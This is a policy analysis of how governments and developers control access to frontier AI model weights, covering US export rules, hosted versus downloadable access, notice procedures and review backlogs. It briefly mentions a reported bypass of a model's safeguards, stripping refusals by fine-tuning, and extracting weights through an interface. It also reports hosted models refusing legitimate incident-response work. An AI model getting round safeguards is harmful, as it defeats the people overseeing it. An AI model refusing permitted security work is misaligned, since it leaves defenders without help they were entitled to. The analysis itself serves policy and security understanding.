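# Controlling access to frontier AI model weights: advance notice, objection, revocation and tracing

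## What model weights are and how access to them is given

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a file of model weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with that file, suitable computers and some software can run the model, whether or not the company that trained it approves. Controlling access to a frontier model (a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time) means controlling the weights, the use of the model over a network, or the computing power that runs it. Until 2026, developers made most decisions about access alone.

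Governments stepped in largely because models became good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's overview of the change in US policy, the AI company Anthropic judged its new model Mythos too dangerous for public release in April 2026 and gave access only to a few dozen security vendors and technology companies and to the US government. Mythos had reportedly found exploitable flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Such a model helps both defenders and attackers, so it matters a good deal who gets it first. Early access gives only a short head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

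### What is in the file

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight or parameter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the model makes a mistake, to improve its next attempt. This process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

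To run a model, a computer needs the weights, the architecture (the design that fixes how the weights combine), and code that carries out the calculations. The weights are the part worth guarding. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls civilian exports with military uses, explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that rivals can often find the architecture and supporting code in public documents, or reconstruct them, with much less effort than training new weights would take.

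The software needed to run an open-weight model is easy to get. The download page for *Kimi-K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes ready-made commands for starting the model in free programs. Suitable chips are harder to get, because they must hold the weights in their own memory while the model runs. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026), by engineers at OpenInfer, describes running an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on eight graphics chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each. The weights alone filled 554 of the combined 768 gigabytes.

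The size of a model's file depends on how precisely the developer stores each weight. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, which a network line carrying ten gigabits a second moves in a little over 13 minutes. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, and the half-terabyte version stores most of them in four bits each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Its file comes to about 1.56 terabytes, or 21 minutes on the same line, based on the figures that Yuan, Xi and Liu (2026) give for a 32-way split in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control*. US companies rarely disclose the size of their best models. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) collects outside estimates of 0.4 to 1.8 trillion weights for OpenAI's GPT-4.

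Copying a weights file means reading its numbers and writing them somewhere else, which leaves the original in place and working as before. An inspector can notice a stolen centrifuge by counting those left in the warehouse, but the number of weights files on a developer's servers is the same before and after a theft. Only the surrounding systems, such as access logs and network monitors, can show that anything happened. BIS wrote in 2025 that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", although the transfer would take about 13 minutes. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is mildly reassuring, but a company can overlook a theft that leaves nothing missing.

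### Forms of access, from most developer control to least

Researchers usually describe access as a gradient. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea to Irene Solaiman, who ranked model releases from fully closed to fully open and argued that each step toward openness gives up some control. Toby Shevlane calls the controlled end "structured access", where the developer provides a model's abilities through an interface that it can monitor and shut off. In practice, the main difference along the gradient is who holds a readable copy of the weights.

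With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over a network. Users may get only a chat application, an interface that lets other programs call the model (an API), or the right to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on their own data without seeing the weights. The provider can watch for abuse, close an account or switch the model off for everyone. The drawback for customers is that their data pass through the provider's machines and the model may refuse legitimate work. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, were investigating a break-in to their own systems. As Commey recounts, commercial hosted models refused to analyse the real attack code, and the staff finished the work with a downloaded model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines.

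A developer may also place its weights with a cloud partner, which runs the model on its behalf. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft and gave everyone else an API. Under such an arrangement the developer can still end access, but it also depends on the partner's security and staff. Even a developer without partners has to protect its weights in several settings. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* reports that the research organisation RAND counted five: training, research, internal use, the public API and installation on a customer's premises.

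For customers that may refuse to send their data out, such as banks or defence ministries, the developer can deliver an encrypted copy of the weights. The customer stores the file on its own machines but cannot read it without a key, which the developer releases only to chips that can prove what hardware and software they are running (a proof known as attestation). To end access, the developer stops supplying keys. This arrangement relies on the hardware keeping the decrypted weights from its owner. US export regulations, administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security, also distinguish between the file and the key. Giving someone access to controlled technology in strongly encrypted form is not an export, provided, among other conditions, that nobody deliberately stores it in one of a list of countries under US arms embargoes. Passing on the key requires the same permission as passing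 on the technology if the sender knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

An ordinary licensed copy is a readable file that comes with a contract. The customer promises to use it for certain purposes, to keep it safe and perhaps to delete it when the contract ends. The developer can sue over a broken promise. It cannot see whether the customer deleted every copy. ("Licence" has two meanings in this field. Here it is a private permission from the developer, while in export law it is a permission from the state.)

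Publishing the weights is the most open way to give access. Published weights often carry licence terms too, and these vary. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 comes under the company's own licence and DeepSeek-R1 under the much looser MIT licence. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, change and resell Kimi K3, but a company that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement. Such a term works on large firms with lawyers and a reputation but does little against anyone else. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Developers also cannot recall weights once they are published. For that reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)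 treats the choice of release channel, including halfway options such as researcher-only access, as one of the most important decisions. Whether the strongest models should be published at all remains in dispute.

One model can be available in several forms at once, and the least restricted form limits how much control the developer has. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Before then, it could cut off a user's access, but now a banned user with enough hardware can download and run the model themselves.

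Government testers' level of access varies. Some work through a hosted interface, which creates no new copy of the weights. Others want fuller access, because they can learn more about what a thief could do with a model if they can retrain it. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, US developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to HSF Kramer.

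Renting computing power provides the hardware to run a model, but not the weights. It matters more for models that need more hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, and Commey concludes that for many people "downloadable" and "usable" remain far apart. Renting closes much of that gap. The cloud company Hyperstack describes serving Kimi K3 on 32 rented Nvidia H100 chips at 64 dollars an hour, with the model answering requests eleven minutes after launch. The price was for spot capacity, which is cheap because the provider can reclaim it, and Hyperstack has an interest in making the process sound easy. Still, a small business or a modest criminal group could afford two dollars per chip per hour. Cloud hosts could therefore be a point of control even for weights that are already public.

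### Export, re-export and deemed export

US controls on weights have mostly used the terms of export law. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, so uploading a weights file from Virginia to a server in Dublin counts as much as putting a disk on a plane. US law still applies to controlled items abroad. If the Dublin office then sends the file to Singapore, that is a re-export, which the Bureau defines as sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another.

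A deemed export occurs when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its researchers, explains that BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in India and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada. If weights are controlled technology, letting that engineer open the weights file in a San Francisco office may need the same permission as sending it to Toronto. AI laboratories hire from many countries, so this rule can burden them more than the rule on shipments.

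The 2025 framework put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time. It exempted published weights and placed no new restriction on use through applications and APIs. The framework never took full effect. Commey notes that in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule.

The developer holds the weights and proposes to share them. The cloud host stores them or rents out the chips, and the customer receives access and usually signs an agreement. The regulator, which in the US is BIS, decides whether to allow the sharing. It seldom decides alone; for example, BIS drew up the 2025 rule with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. Courts become involved when someone challenges the decision. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government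 in June 2026 after its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models.

### Four ways for an authority to step in

The procedures differ mainly in what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Procedure | What the developer does | What silence from the authority means |
|---|---|---|
| Notification only | Tells the authority about the step | Nothing: the step may go ahead regardless |
| Notice and objection | Announces the step and waits for a fixed period, the objection window | Permission, once the window closes |
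| Licence | Applies and waits for an answer | No permission |
| Order after the event | Acts freely, then obeys any order that comes | Access continues |

The 2025 framework combined two of these. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any user in any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and approved recipients. For small quantities of advanced chips going to most countries, the exporter only had to notify BIS. BIS can also require a licence from a single company, without a general rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter that names the company and the item. Nvidia received such letters about its chip sales to China.

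US merger law uses a notice and objection system, in which companies planning a large takeover must file and, in most cases, wait 30 days while the authorities decide whether to intervene. Such a system gives a developer a date to plan around. But if the regulator is slow or understaffed, the public bears the consequences, because the developer can proceed after the deadline even if nobody has read the notice. Under a licensing system, the applicant would have to wait. The voluntary review in the June 2026 executive order has a similar period of up to 30 days but no formal power to object, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

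Regulating by order after access has been given avoids paperwork until something goes wrong, but whether the order works depends on the form of access. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models already in service, Anthropic could comply by switching the models off because it was hosting them. If customers had held readable copies of the weights, the order would have worked only on those willing to delete them.

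## Deciding which models and which transfers need notice

A notice rule has to define which models it covers and which acts involving those models require notice. If it is too broad, officials spend the limited time they have to object on notices about harmless models, and if it is too narrow, dangerous transfers go ahead without notice. Lawmakers and regulators can select models by the computing used to train them, their performance in tests, their rank against rival models, or the size of the company that made them.

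### Which models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Hogan Lovells' briefing *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that BIS set a threshold of 10^26 operations in its January 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, so ten thousand of them would need nearly four months at full speed to reach the threshold. Developers plan runs of that size well ahead and can calculate whether they will cross the threshold before they start, which suits a system of advance notice.

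The same number of training operations can produce models of very different ability. Better methods produce more capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, while a badly designed run can cross it and produce a mediocre model. BIS dealt with part of this problem by adding a moving floor. The rule's text, which the online AI policy archive AGORA reproduces as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The rule therefore covered a model only if its training operations reached both 10^26 and this floor. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would fall outside the rule, even if efficient training had made it better than the published one.

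The floor made the rule depend partly on how a model ranked against published models, not only on compute. This is sensible, since requiring a licence for a model's weights achieves little when a rival can download an equally capable model. But it also means that whoever publishes next partly decides which models need a licence. If BIS had been enforcing the rule when Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, that release could have raised the floor for American companies. An average over many benchmarks can also hide the skill that matters, since a closed model may match a published one overall but be far better at breaking into computers. The rule described the comparison as an "aggregate" of benchmarks in one provision and an "average" in another. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to confirm that a model fell outside the rule.

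Ranking also makes coverage temporary. Open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in the UK cyber tests, so a rule limited to models ahead of the best open-weight one might stop covering a model within about half a year. That is tolerable if the aim is to protect a head start. The harder problem is timing, because a developer learns a model's rank only after training it and cannot see its competitors' unreleased models.

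Testing for dangerous abilities measures a model's potential for harm more directly. A regulator could, for instance, require notice for any model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws above a certain rate. The US government acted on a concern of this kind in June 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had told officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and unlock such skills. Anthropic replied that other models already in service could do the same (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026). Because officials published no threshold, outsiders could not judge whether this answered the concern.

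A capability trigger depends heavily on who does the testing and how hard they try. Testers who use the customer version, with its refusals switched on, will underestimate what a thief could do with the weights. A secret test, such as the classified benchmark behind the 2026 US reviews, stops developers from tuning a model to pass it, but also stops them from checking how their model would score. Testing can't start until the model exists, and by then the weights are already on the developer's servers and perhaps a partner's. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could at least give developers a common threshold by publishing the technical parameters that concern it under 0Y521, a holding category of the control list.

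Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill instead sets its threshold by company size. It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Accountants can check these figures, and a company knows early in the year whether the law will apply to it. However, a size threshold exempts a small laboratory with one very strong model, and it covers a large developer's weak models unless the law adds a second test. If a large developer licenses its weights to a small firm, that firm's transfers are also exempt unless the law extends the duty to whoever receives the weights.

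All of these triggers are hard to apply to later versions of a model, whether made by fine-tuning, quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits) or distillation. Distillation trains a different, usually smaller model to imitate the answers of a large one, and the new model contains none of the original weights.

| Trigger | Fine-tuned copy | Compressed copy | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
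| Training compute | Caught if the original's operations still count | Caught on the same condition, since compression adds almost none | Usually escapes, because its own training run is small |
| Tested capability | Needs a new test, since further training can add skills or strip out refusals | Caught unless compression destroys the skill | Caught if it has learned the skill |
| Rank against current models | Caught while it stays near the top | Can slip below the line with little real loss of ability | Often escapes by landing just behind the original |
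| Developer size | Escapes if a small customer does the work | Escapes in the same way | Escapes if a small firm does the distilling |

BIS closed some of these gaps in 2025. For weights produced abroad, a note to the rule covered any version that had been fine-tuned, quantized or changed by other post-training techniques, so a four-bit copy made in Singapore would have stayed under control. Operators of approved data centres could fine-tune a covered model outside the closest US allies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 25 per cent of the original training operations. For a model at the 10^26 line, that still allowed a great deal of fine-tuning, up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations. A distilled model does not fit the note's wording easily, because distillation produces a new set of weights.

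Regulators would do better to combine triggers than to look for a perfect one. Compute and company size are known early, so they can determine who has to file. Test results arrive late but measure the danger more directly, so they are a better basis for an objection. Any version that contains a covered model's weights could stay covered until tests show that it has lost the capabilities of concern. Distilled models don't contain those weights, so only testing can reliably identify which of them to cover.

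### The short life of control number 4E091

In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of advanced closed models to the US export control list under a new code, 4E091. BIS argued that such models could help people without specialist training design chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. The rule took effect on 13 January, but BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

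The worldwide licence requirement covered exports from the United States, onward shipments, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS would presume against granting a licence for any recipient based outside the United States and 18 close allies. If someone abroad trained a covered model in a facility whose advanced chips fell under US export law, the resulting weights fell under it too, even if no American had handled them.

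Under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, exporters did not need to apply for a licence if the recipient belonged to a company based in a listed country and was located outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargo. The building that held the weights also had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. A British company could therefore have kept an American developer's weights in a suitable data centre in Poland without anyone applying for a licence. Because Poland was not on the list, a Polish company in the same building would have needed a licence, which BIS expected to refuse.

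The control did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. BIS's conditions for approved data centres also stated that they did not prevent anyone from deliberately publishing weights. An American developer would therefore have needed permission to send a closed model to one firm in Warsaw, but could have posted the same file online for everybody. Companies that make their money from closed models seldom want to do this, so the gap may have mattered little in practice. But the control relied on developers' commercial interest to prevent publication, the most drastic kind of transfer.

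The exclusion of open-weight models has continued after the rule ended. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept the text private. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. Officials told AI companies that they were considering extending it to these models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

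BIS never enforced the weights control. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the new administration promised to rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule while its formal removal was pending. Officials argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. However, the official online code still contained exception AIA in August 2026.

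The control formally ended on 19 November 2026, after 22 months in the regulations, when a new interim rule took effect. The rule was mainly about foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, but it also removed 4E091, exception AIA and the claim over foreign-made weights, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). BIS describes the change as formalising the rescission it announced in May 2025.

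No general US licence requirement now names model weights. If unpublished weights count as an item under the export regulations, they are treated like most unlisted goods and data. An exporter can send them to most countries without a licence, but needs one for embargoed destinations and for certain users and uses, such as foreign military intelligence. Officials can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026. A developer can therefore look up the rules on destinations, users and uses, but not whether its model is dangerous enough to prompt such a letter.

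### Which acts

If BIS brought back a control on weights, it would most clearly cover sending a readable weights file from California to a customer in Brazil. The exception for strongly encrypted files would still apply.

Loading weights at a foreign data centre is also an export, even when the developer owns the building and gives no customer access to the file. It differs from other transfers in who can read the file once it arrives, and BIS's 2025 conditions for approved data centres placed considerable emphasis on this. Outside the listed countries, an operator could store covered weights only if a company from a listed country owned or ran the site and met the security standards, and it could never store them in a country under arms embargo. The standards required storage devices that no other organisation shared.

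A foreign company may rent computers in the United States, train its own model on them and then download the weights. The customer is then the first to export the weights, but BIS warned cloud providers in 2025 that they could be helping to break the law in such a case. It told them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and either to apply for a licence or to tell the customer to do so.

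Showing the weights to a foreign employee is a deemed export. The 2025 rule required no licence for permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed countries, so a laboratory in San Francisco could have let an Indian engineer on its staff work with the weights. A visiting Indian academic would not have qualified. The June 2026 letter was much stricter and covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted those employees from the restriction on one of the two models, Mythos 5.

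Queries from abroad make up by far the largest number of cases, and the law on them is the least settled.

### Whether hosted access is an export

When a customer in Toronto queries a model hosted in Virginia, the customer receives text and the weights stay in Virginia. BIS long treated such remote use as outside export law. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that remote use of software is not an export when no technology or source code passes to the user. Cloud companies have relied on them widely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The Diffusion Rule kept this position, with one reservation for approved data centres, where API access would stay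 unrestricted unless the United States adopted equivalent limits for computers in the United States.

Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that power, and WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently on the premise that the law needed changing. The bill had not passed by mid-November 2026. I would give it less weight than the opinions, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

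Commerce took the opposite view in its letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026, which required a licence before any export of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person and treated access through an API as a release of controlled technology. According to Mayer Brown, the legal grounds were a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

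The government's case is stronger on substance than on wording. The statute defines technology broadly, as tangible or intangible information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and a model that returns working attack code sends useful information abroad. A foreign rival could also collect enough answers to distil its own model. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared this from a group linked to China, though the report had a single source and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

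The objections are mostly that export rules do not fit this case. Commerce did not identify a controlled item that the models were necessary for, which the definition of technology requires. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered Canadian lawyers as well as Russian officers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that export law deals with transfers across borders, while these models' weights stay in the United States and only their abilities are available worldwide. Mayer Brown offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive output and was not claiming power over AI models in general. That reading is easier to defend, but while it would support a control on attack code, it would hardly support barring all foreigners from using the models.

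The broad reading was also hard to obey. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut out everybody. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce eased the restriction for selected organisations on 26 June, still using the language of exports and licences, and had lifted it altogether by 1 July. In the November 2026 chip rule, BIS then claimed power over some remote use of computing without waiting for Congress, though WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it. Developers of hosted models still have three old opinions that conflict with a short-lived letter.

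Hosted access can become a transfer of the weights if enough data leaks through the connection. Under BIS's 2025 security standards, if someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, closely reviewed API. Extracting a file the size of Kimi K3's in six months would require a transfer rate of only about 100 kilobytes a second.

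### Matching the requirement to the act

Whether an act requires notice or a licence should depend mainly on whether anyone can undo it. If officials miss the deadline on a notice, the damage is limited if the developer can still cut off access, but lasting if a stranger already has a readable copy. The table proposes rules on this basis for a model that meets the trigger. US law in December 2026 requires much less.

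| Act | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sending readable weights to an outside organisation abroad | Licence | Nobody can confirm later that the recipient deleted every copy |
| Sending strongly encrypted weights without the key | Neither | The recipient cannot run the model; the requirement should attach to the key |
| Loading weights at a foreign site that the developer controls | Notice | The developer can still delete the file, but officials need time to check the site and the country |
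| Loading readable weights on a foreign host's machines | Licence, unless the authority has already approved the host | The host's staff and government may be able to reach the file |
| Giving a permanent foreign employee access to the weights | Neither, if the developer limits and logs copying | A licence for each engineer would burden laboratories heavily, and good internal security covers the same risk |
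| Giving a foreign visitor a readable copy | Licence | The visitor can leave with the file |
| Opening hosted access to users abroad | One notice before launch | The developer can close accounts or switch the model off |
| Answering each query from abroad | Neither | The weights do not move, and nobody could review millions of requests a day |
| Renting computers to a foreign company that trains a covered model | Notice when training starts, licence before the weights leave | The provider can see a large training run before there is a file to export |
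| Publishing the weights | Notice at least | No later order can recall them, although the 2025 rule exempted publication |

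## Writing the notice and setting the deadline

Officials judge a transfer mostly from what the developer sends them in the notice, and they can learn almost nothing about the danger from a model's name and a date. No US rule specifies what a notice about weights must contain, but export officials already ask exporters of advanced chips about their shipments, and most of those questions also apply to weights.

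### What the notice should contain

| Item | What the developer states | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, training compute, the model it derives from, and an identifying code for each file | Whether the file that leaves later is the one in the notice |
| Form of access | Hosted use, encrypted copy or readable copy; any right to fine-tune | Whether anyone could undo the step |
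| Recipient and owners | Legal name, every parent company, and the users the recipient will serve | Whether a barred company stands behind the buyer |
| Location | Each data centre, including backup sites | Which governments could reach the machines |
| Custody | Who runs the machines, who holds the keys and who can copy files | How many people could take the weights |
| Test results | Scores for dangerous skills, the version tested, the testers and their methods | How much harm a thief or a hostile customer could do |
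| Safeguards | Refusals, monitoring, customer checks and logs | Which protections would still work in the recipient's hands |
| Withdrawal plan | Who can end access, by what means and how fast | Whether the developer could obey a later order |

A hash identifies a model better than a version name does, because a developer can change a model without renaming it. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The developer can share the hash without revealing the model, since nobody can work back from it to the weights. A copy with its weights reduced to four-bit precision has a different hash from the original, so the notice has to list both. With hosted access the hash proves less, since neither the customer nor the reviewer can see which file is in use.

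Regulators can borrow from the chip rule of November 2026 when deciding what the notice must say about the recipient. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters who ship advanced chips to US-owned buyers in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to report to BIS every month. They must list each party and its role, the headquarters of each parent company, the final destination, any end users other than the buyer, the product, the quantity and the date. Ownership matters because a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Shenzhen. For weights, the quantity would be the number of copies, and the developer can vouch only for the copies it made.

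Some recipients will not say who owns them or whom they serve. For chip exports, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre can't or won't describe its checks on its own customers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A notice rule could apply the same presumption when the ownership box is left blank, because otherwise the recipients that disclose the least would be the hardest to object to.

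Test results need more explanation for models than for chips. BIS asks chip exporters for evidence of customer checks, the recipient's security and third-party testing (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A laboratory can measure a chip's speed once and the figure holds for every chip of that type, but a model's score depends on how hard the testers tried. The notice should therefore give the hours they spent and the tools they used. If the recipient will get a readable copy of the weights, the scores should come from a version of the model with its refusals removed, because the recipient can remove them by further training.

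Developers are most likely to fill the withdrawal plan with generalities. A reviewer who had asked Anthropic before June 2026 whether it could cut off one country by the next day would have learned that it could not, before it needed to. If the recipient holds a readable copy of the weights, an honest plan would admit that the developer can only ask the recipient to delete it.

A complete notice is also useful to thieves, since it lists where the weights are and who can access them. US merger law exempts companies' filings from public-records requests, and a notice system for weights would need at least the same protection. Notices could also omit details that reviewers don't need, such as the names of the staff who hold the keys.

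### What happens if the authority does not answer

The most important choice in designing the procedure is what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. US agencies have tried several answers.

| Procedure | Period | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Large mergers | 30 days; 15 for cash tender offers | The companies may complete the deal |
| Trials of new drugs in people | 30 days | The trial may start |
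| Certain encryption products | 30 days | The exporter may ship under a licence exception |
| New chemicals, before 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company may start production |
| New chemicals, since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company must keep waiting |
| Certain advanced chips for China and other embargoed countries | 25 days | The exporter has no confirmation number and cannot use the exception |

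In merger review, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department can extend the initial 30-day waiting period by demanding more documents, a step called a second request. They do this in roughly 2 per cent of cases. The remaining deals go ahead when the period ends, or earlier if the agencies agree, but the government can still sue after the companies have merged. A court can order a merged company to be broken up, though this is slow and expensive, whereas no court could reliably undo the release of a readable copy of the weights.

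The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the same default for drug trials. A sponsor may begin 30 days after the agency receives its application unless officials impose a "clinical hold", which stops all or part of the trial. Officials can also impose a hold after the trial has started. This arrangement suits trials because they are small and doctors can stop giving the drug. Hosted access to a model is similar in that the provider can cut it off.

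Makers of some encryption products submit a classification request to BIS. If BIS does not object within 30 days, they may export under an exception to the licence requirement, although some sales, such as those to certain foreign governments, still need a licence. This is the closest precedent in subject matter because encryption software, like model weights, is a file that anyone can copy. The risks are less similar, because good encryption was already widely available abroad when the United States relaxed its controls.

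US chemicals law shows what happens when lawmakers change the default. Under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical, and could go ahead if the agency took no action. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, the manufacturer has had to wait for the EPA's decision even if the agency is late, though the agency must then refund the company's fee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA had finished fewer than a tenth of these reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. The change of default does not explain all of the delay, because Congress also asked for a more demanding review and the agency was short of staff.

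### The 25-day notice for chips

Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), a licence exception for certain advanced chips, falls between these two defaults. It covers exports to Macau and to countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and to companies with headquarters or parent companies there. The most powerful chips designed for data centres don't qualify. BIS (2024) split the exception in two that April, keeping the notice requirement for these destinations and dropping it for a group of less sensitive ones.

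Under the procedure in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024), the exporter files a notice at least 25 calendar days before shipping. The notice includes the chip's total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules), its performance density, and documents showing whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres. During those 25 days, BIS may tell the exporter that it needs a licence. If BIS does not, its online tracking system is due to show either a confirmation number or a refusal on day 25. The exporter enters the confirmation number in the electronic customs declaration.

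An exporter who hears nothing therefore has to look up the answer and cannot treat silence as permission. If the system failed to produce an answer on day 25, the exporter would still have no number to declare. In this respect NAC resembles a licence with a very short deadline. It also differs from merger review because officials can enforce it at the border, where a shipment without a valid declaration is likely to attract attention. Uploaded model weights do not pass through customs, so to give a confirmation number the same force, regulators would have to require someone else to ask for it, such as the cloud host that receives the file or the service that releases the decryption keys.

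NAC appears to have survived the chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The exception is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so cancelling that rule did not in itself abolish it. Holland & Knight's list of the exceptions that BIS removed includes Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, but not NAC. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS kept another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, and does not mention NAC being removed. This is good evidence that NAC survived, but it is not proof. It is less clear whether every step above still applies, because the Diffusion Rule changed the notification procedure, as Mondaq points out, and cancelling it may have changed the procedure again. Exporters need to check the current regulation before they count on 25 days.

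### What a backlog does

Suppose an office receives 120 notices a year and each takes ten reviewer-days, for a total of 1,200. Five reviewers who each work 220 days a year supply 1,100 reviewer-days, enough for 110 notices. The office is 8 per cent short, which would look like a minor staffing problem in most budgets.

If notices arrive evenly and reviewers take them in order, each review lasts about 17 calendar days, and the wait for a free reviewer grows by about 33 days a year. If the deadline passes without a response, the result depends on whether the rules treat silence as approval or refusal.

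| Rule | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Silence permits, 30-day window | About 6 transfers have gone ahead without a full review | About 46 have |
| Agency must decide | 10 notices in the backlog; a new one waits 33 days for a reviewer | 50 in the backlog; a new one waits 166 days |
| Notification only | Every transfer has gone ahead, and 10 notices are unread | Every transfer has gone ahead, and 50 are unread |

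If a developer may proceed when the agency doesn't respond, the backlog never gets very long because notices leave it when their deadlines pass, but the public bears the risk from those nobody read. If the developer must wait for a decision, the backlog grows, and after five years a new applicant would wait more than five months for review to begin. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the frontier, so a comparable model might be free to download before the agency decided. Requiring the agency to refund fees when it misses a deadline, as the EPA must, could lengthen the delays if those fees fund the reviewers.

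A longer window delays the first lapses but does not fix the shortage of reviewers. Notices start to lapse after about five months with a 30-day window and after a little over two years with a 90-day window. From then on, ten a year lapse in both cases. Under a NAC-style deadline, officials must instead answer on day 25 even if nobody has finished the review, so a shortage of reviewers leads to hurried approvals or refusals.

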